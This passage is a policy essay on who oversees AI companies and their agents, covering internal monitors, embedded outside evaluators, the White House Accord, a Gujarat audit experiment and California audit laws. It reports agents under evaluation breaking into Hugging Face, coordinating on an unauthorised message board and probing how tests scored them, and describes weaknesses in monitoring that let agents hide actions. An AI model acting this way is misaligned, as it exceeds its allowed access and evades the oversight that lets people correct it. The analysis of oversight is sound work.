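Baum and colleagues would have one person answer for whatever the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions when she set its rules. They then ask whether the failure was in those rules, their translation into the system, the agent's compliance with them, or the inspection afterwards. Where to look for responsibility depends on the kind of failure, so the investigation can also identify an engineer who configured the system badly.

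In their account, however, the principal is the one who answers. That works well for a research leader who is embarrassed by a rude letter, but not for a manufacturer that profits from a hidden defect.

Defenders of several approvers can reply that each person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people are added. The law could impose the full fine of 6 on each supervisor who skipped the check, and each would then have as much reason to check as if she were the only supervisor. This requires a record of who approved what. AULA would link each approval to a named person, although Blycha and colleagues concede that this doesn't prevent somebody from approving without thinking. They also describe a precedent in China's Tang Code, which divided liability for an official error among the ranks that had handled the matter and treated the official who first made the error as the main offender.

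They can also reply that a single supervisor is easier to bribe into silence than several, and that clear responsibility is of little use if nobody discovers the harm.

I think accountability for the agent's actions is best kept separate from the power to veto them. One named person would follow the agent's work and answer for every approval, so she couldn't shift the blame to colleagues. A second person, who answers to a different body, could veto a short list of irreversible acts, such as releasing a product after a failed safety test. The second person would have to decide before seeing the first person's verdict, and the veto wouldn't reduce the first person's liability. Routine acts would need no second approval, which minimizes delays and wrongful blocks.

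The company shouldn't draw up the list of irreversible acts alone, because a loyal agent could help it classify a dangerous release as routine.

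## Layers of oversight at the leading AI companies

Banks had to work out who checks whom long before AI companies did, and many use a pattern called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who do the risky work and manage its risks from day to day. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board of directors rather than to management.

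Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt this pattern. He argued that it could reveal risks that no team was covering and help boards oversee management.

At the manufacturer, the engineers who run the testing agent would watch it every day, a safety department would decide how large a crack is acceptable, and an internal auditor would check whether the safety department did its job. This would give the company three chances to catch an agent that deceives it. But all these people work for the company, so they protect customers much less if the company wants to hide the defect. The leading AI companies began giving outsiders access in 2026, on very different terms.

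### Checks inside the companies

AI companies use their own agents to write a growing share of their code, and another AI system often monitors those agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by University of Oxford and SaferAI researchers, who used disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to build a composite picture of a typical AI developer. OpenAI says one of its models monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and delivers its review about half an hour after a session. Anthropic uses a layered pipeline in which people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

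These monitors cover much of what an agent does but can prevent little of it. An agent that acts every ten seconds performs 180 actions in half an hour, and the company may have merged the new code before the warning arrives. Human reviewers also check the code, but they read the agent's own account of what it did and tend to accept it. When the company switches to a new model, the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behavior until somebody updates them.

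The researchers couldn't tell from the companies' published safety frameworks who can pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but no named role can withdraw that approval. Somebody inside each company may well have this power, but outsiders can't hold that person to account without knowing who it is.

More is public about OpenAI's committees. In 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had put all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates every year (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The rotation is meant to bring in fresh views, but these come only from other OpenAI employees. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

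OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's separate Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee therefore has more power than the monitors or the advisory group, but it sees much less of what the agents do and depends on what staff tell it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

These internal layers faced a serious test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which it published that August, allows a rough timeline:

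| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside reviewers published reports |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it.

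This should have been a relatively easy case, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack and every reason to want a warning. The difficulty was noticing the harm in time, not getting a supervisor to report it. Hugging Face could also see the damage to its own servers. Customers who buy a part with a concealed defect have no such evidence, so if a loyal agent were involved in a case like that, perhaps nobody outside the company would raise the alarm.

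OpenAI then let in two nonprofit research groups, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

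It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have published on its own. Tomek Korbak, who was the company's main technical contact for the outside reviewers, wrote in a post that they had revealed the scale of the incident (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). But OpenAI released its own report on the same day, so one can't compare what it said before and after the review.

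According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the reviewers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

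The reviewers also acknowledged that some of their judgement calls had been influenced by worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. OpenAI didn't have to pay or threaten anybody to have this influence, because the reviewers already knew that their field depends on companies giving them access.

A second exercise gives clearer evidence of what outsiders can add. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new ones, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They found these within three weeks, although OpenAI's own staff knew the system far better.

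OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses, but the two groups hadn't verified this when they announced their findings in October. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had.

### The White House Accord

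On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It resembles the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. An analysis in the National Law Review sets out its four layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What it can stop | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
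| Internal controls | Models during training and use | Left to the company | The internal team |
| Internal team | Whether the controls work and staff fix the problems found | Nothing specified | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Nothing specified | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Reports from the internal team and the auditor | Has to ensure that problems are fixed, but the means are left open | No duty to publish |

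The company sets up or chooses all four. The Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test anything or whether the public will see the results.

Having both an internal team and an external auditor makes detection more reliable, but both report to the same committee. If the committee ignores half of the problems reported to it, at least half of all problems remain uncorrected, however many auditors there are. The Accord doesn't say what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

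The agreement is not legally binding, because it creates no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. According to the National Law Review's analysis, leaving out technical detail has an advantage, since a rule that requires effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one that prescribes how to build a model.

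In early December, officials met the companies and announced some dates. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, each company agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, which is a weaker promise. The order of the dates is a little awkward, because an auditor who starts on time may have to wait a month for the standards.

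### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to taking in these evaluators as a first step. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day to follow.

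An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. An auditor who sees only the finished model has to rely on the company's account of most of this.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test the models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. The agreement isn't exclusive. Anthropic plans to work with other evaluators, and Accenture with other developers.

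The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no customer has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture.

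An unwelcome finding could therefore lose Accenture the evaluation contract and also damage a partnership in which it sells its clients help with the models it is supposed to criticise. Researchers who published a letter on the day of the announcement would exclude evaluators with other significant business of this kind. But Accenture also has a reputation to protect, and an evaluator that nobody believes is worth little to Anthropic or other developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people trust their reports. Faculty has not yet published one, so there is no evidence either way.

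Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks much more independent. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

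METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction it thinks is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right is useful because a company that redacts a damaging passage without good reason risks a public complaint.

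Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers of access, and so far only METR has reached it. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier answer a narrow question and need Anthropic's consent to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism.

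### How independent METR is

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. METR also gets free access to the companies' models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and it came out of the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic has close links. People in the same movement may have the same blind spots or find it hard to criticise friends.

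METR's published work gives some reason to trust it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey whose small sample and loosely framed questions revealed little about the overall level of risk. For another review, METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and published its opinion of Anthropic's redactions. METR doesn't seem to have lost its access because of the criticism.

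Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. Six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. We will therefore learn more from their findings about the areas they reached than about the company as a whole.

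The ban on sharing architectural details could also matter, because an evaluator would want to know early about a design whose stored memories people can't read. Anthropic fears that such details would leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share them, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. That leaves the company to judge whether the stakes are high enough.

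### Who controls what an evaluator publishes

METR's new terms are a considerable change. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an undated post about its earlier work, described only informal trials with AI companies and no formal commitment to access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the post about the evaluation.

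Amodei had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators.

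Both companies partly dispute this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

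The companies worry, with good reason, that an evaluator who sits among their researchers will learn things a rival would pay for. They have discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If METR found that a training method had taught a model to deceive, it might be unable to explain the danger without describing the method. Having an employee watch would protect the secret, but it would discourage staff from telling the evaluator anything their managers wouldn't like.

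Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without agreed standards, the companies can use access as leverage over what evaluators report. The dispute supports her claim, because the terms changed within days and the evaluators would have had no rule to appeal to if the terms had changed back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

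Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this. Wang wrote that OpenAI's remaining staff would now be afraid to speak.

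OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

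The three researchers had written to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to them.

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, notes that most outside commenters believed the researchers, but those commenters hadn't seen the evidence either. A company does need to be able to fire someone who leaks its secrets.

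Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make its oversight worse. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has an independent 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator will hear of it about 88% of the time. If each employee's chance falls to 2% because they don't know what got their colleagues fired, the evaluator will hear of it only about 33% of the time. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing a clear rule on what employees may tell an evaluator.

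### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test the monitoring system again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

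Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, but it has narrower terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | With employees OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
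| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the findings |

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. In the example of the 20 employees, an evaluator who could speak to only five of them would hear of the problem 41% of the time instead of 88%, even if nobody was afraid to speak. The figure would be lower still if OpenAI left the best-informed people off the list.

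Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which contain some protection. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, though not what it was.

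Several critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge, but he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the organisations are credible.

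OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work there, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

When Apollo reports on the narrow question of whether training rewarded a model for subverting its controls, readers will know what it examined, whereas a general review of a company can end in vague reassurance. But an evaluator limited to agreed claims is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to list. METR's agreement deals with this better because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

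Goodfire's role is further from supervision. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence but also shows how much the people who examine a company can gain from its goodwill.

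### What no layer can stop

Most of these evaluators look for models that misbehave against their developer's wishes. A perfectly loyal model could pass Apollo's tests even if OpenAI's managers were using it to mislead customers. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to covering such a case, because it allows METR to report on the company's practices as well as its models. But some of the evidence might be in customer data or legal advice, which METR's staff can't see.

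None of the outside evaluators has an announced power to halt anything. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic has said it will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work. The evaluators can publish their findings, and a company may find it hard to ignore one that alarms customers, investors or legislators. But a finding takes time to have an effect, and a company may train and release a new model within the four months that Apollo needs for its study.

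The board committees can act faster, and OpenAI's can hold back a release. These committees are better placed to overrule a reckless manager than to stop a risk that the whole company wants to take, because directors are supposed to look after the company's interests.

Courts are more independent, since the company doesn't choose the judge or the prosecutor. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state filed the suit four months after the attack and still has to prove the allegation.

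Legislators could give outside auditors stronger powers, and several audit laws are under discussion. For now, if METR's six staff concluded that a training run at Anthropic was too dangerous to continue, they could tell the public without asking permission, but Anthropic could carry on with it.

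## Who chooses, pays and checks the supervisors

METR has desks at Anthropic and can criticise the company without asking permission, but it is there because Anthropic invited it. A supervisor's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, what she may see, what she may publish, how long she serves and who can dismiss her. A company can put pressure on her through any of these that it controls.

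A company that selects its own supervisor can pick one who has been lenient with others. It doesn't have to ask her for a favour, and she may believe that her standards are reasonable. But other supervisors will notice that lenient ones get the work, which gives them a reason to be lenient too.

A fee that depends on the verdict obviously puts pressure on the supervisor. A flat fee can have a similar effect if the company being checked can hire someone else next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge companies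 upfront. A company could then no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still go to a different agency next time.

A manufacturer that controls access can make an honest supervisor ineffective, even if it neither chose nor paid her. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators get anything from no time before a model's release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose the manufacturer's supervisor can read 40 test files a day, and three of its 1,000 files record a failed test. If the manufacturer gives her five days, she reads 200 files and has a 51% chance of missing all three failures and giving it a clean report. If it gives her 20 days, she reads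 800, and the chance falls below 1%.

A company that controls publication can soften or delay a finding. Its control also keeps the supervisor from building a reputation for honesty, because outsiders can't tell whether reports are severe or lenient without seeing them.

A supervisor on a one-year contract has to worry about renewal every year, while one who stays for 15 years may come to see the company's staff as colleagues. When Congress reformed auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A single fixed term of a few years would help with both problems, though the supervisor would leave just when she knew the company best.

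A company can in effect dismiss a supervisor without sacking her, by cancelling her pass or reassigning the staff who help her. Requiring the company to publish its reasons would discourage this, but it could still let her contract expire without giving a reason.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on several of these parts comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

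The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

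Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half the plants. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 plants under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
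- A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

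The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they didn't compete with the auditors they were checking.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a plant that looked exceptionally clean would have attracted attention.

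Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors' readings had been too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The new rules raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of that gap. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference didn't come from hiring better auditors.

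A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. This comparison excludes plants that were also in a separate experiment with more frequent inspections. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report could hurt them most, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

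It's impossible to tell from this experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed some plants with only central payment, others with only repeat checks, and so on for all 16 combinations, with about 30 plants in each. The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further. But the comparison between years wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed too.

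The four changes may also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep it and take a bribe as well. With repeat checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired by the plant. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs still has a reason to invent her readings. A law that copied only one change might therefore achieve much less than a quarter of the improvement.

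### A field with few qualified evaluators

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Central payment should be the easiest of the four changes to copy for AI. The companies could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund could pay their evaluators. This works with three evaluators as well as with 30, and a company would gain nothing by withholding an evaluator's next contract. But somebody trustworthy has to run the fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

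Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations can currently examine the most advanced AI models, whereas the Gujarat study drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Suppose six organisations are competent to evaluate a particular company. If two work for a rival, one sells the company's products and one has no staff free, only two remain in the draw. Each can then expect to be assigned the company again about every other year, so a lenient report now could still bring a favour later.

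AI companies may also object to an evaluator for fear of losing trade secrets. As a compromise, a company could be allowed to reject a name from the draw, but it should have to give a reason, and somebody else should decide whether the reason is good enough. If every company could reject one evaluator without explanation, they might all reject the strictest, who would then get no work.

Repeat checks are harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two teams that evaluate an AI model may honestly disagree because they used different tests or because the developer changed the model between their visits. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team would then encourage them to use the same tests and so miss the same defects. It would be better to base a bonus on finding secretly planted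 defects, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. A government institute could take the place of the engineering colleges, as long as it didn't compete with the evaluators for work.

Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because an honest report could lead to a penalty. The same reforms would probably make reports about AI more truthful, but a company may not behave any better if it has little to fear from a truthful report.

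### Standards that evaluators have proposed

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI. It recommends that independent auditors verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security, with access to non-public information. An audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a test of one model can't show how the company will act on the result.

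They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company says | The best existing practice, proposed as a minimum for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more secret information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
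| AAL-3 | More, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The top level matters most for a loyal agent, because the agent and the company would be deceiving the auditor together. An auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may discover that a manufacturer's agent is hiding defects from the manufacturer, but she can't rule out that the agent and the manufacturer are both hiding defects from her.

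Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If the manufacturer replaced the model behind its testing agent, last month's audit would no longer count. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, and the full report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator.

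To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. It leaves open how auditors should be paid, which is the part of independence that the Gujarat experiment changed most directly. It recommends only that people urgently explore ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

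Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to a model and read its answers, and they learn little about how the company built it. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information, such as the results of the company's own tests. At the highest, they can examine all of its internal workings and retrain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, so a company can call almost any access appropriate. The three levels are meant to fill that gap.

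Proposals differ more on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms* commits the organisation to refuse work that would misrepresent its research and to keep anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Applied to Accenture, the second rule would remove an evaluator who owned Anthropic shares but would not affect the firm's partnership with Anthropic. The disclosure rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* would require the public to be told of the partnership. The researchers who published an open letter when Anthropic announced the arrangement would go furthest and exclude an evaluator with that much other business with Anthropic.

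A rule about individuals is easiest to apply in a small field, because the organisation can send someone else. But it doesn't help when the whole organisation depends on the company. Excluding the organisation solves that problem, though it shortens an already short list of evaluators.

### The evaluators' own interests

Evaluators gain from some of the rules they propose. Several people who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Others work for UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The paper recommends audits in government purchasing and says governments should require their AI suppliers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. It notes that not every contributor endorses every claim.

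Apollo Research has argued that outside assessments of training runs should become standard. The assessors would examine earlier versions of a model, the rewards used to train it and how the developer responded to warning signs, because tests of the finished model may not reveal whether it is scheming. Apollo says it intends to carry out these assessments itself.

None of this makes the recommendations wrong, since the people who understand evaluation best are usually those who do it. A rule is more suspicious when it benefits only its supporters. A waiting period before evaluators can join an AI company also keeps them out of well-paid jobs. A demanding accreditation test burdens established evaluators very little and may keep new ones out, which would leave companies with the same few to choose from. Rules against evaluators doing other business with AI companies favour small specialists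 by excluding large consulting firms, but they also address a real conflict of interest.

The field is so small that the same people often write its standards. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, for example, helped write both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Charnock and colleagues. When proposals share authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been written independently. Insurers, customers and people from older auditing professions should also have a say in the rules.

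### California's auditors and verifiers

California adopted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates who may sell an audit, and SB 813 creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise. Neither requires a company to have an audit. The state's Government Operations Agency administers both laws.

From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or carries out an audit of whether a company's AI controls comply with California law must first register, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor has to submit contact details, any certificates, a short description of its services and an account of its methods, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency handling registration must state publicly that registration isn't an endorsement.

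An auditor may not audit a company if she has a financial, business or other relationship, apart from the audit fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence. She also can't audit her own work for the company. The audit firm can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit. These rules might exclude a firm with ties like Accenture's, but the agency and the courts will have to decide what "reasonably" means.

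The law is weaker on auditors' future jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so she can start negotiating the day after it ends.

The auditor gives her report to the company she audited. The report must describe each deficiency and any gaps in what the company let her see, and she must keep a copy for ten years. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send the report to the state or publish it. If the manufacturer hired an auditor and she found the concealed defect, her legal duty would be to tell the manufacturer. The law protects employees of the audit firm who tell the authorities that the firm has broken the auditing rules, but it doesn't protect them for reporting the defect.

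The agency may investigate an auditor after somebody reports her. It can then remove her from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but only after giving her written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates them instead of the agency.

SB 813 sets a higher standard. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization" and procedures for suspending or removing one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the grounds the agency must consider for removal, including conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also convene advisory working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

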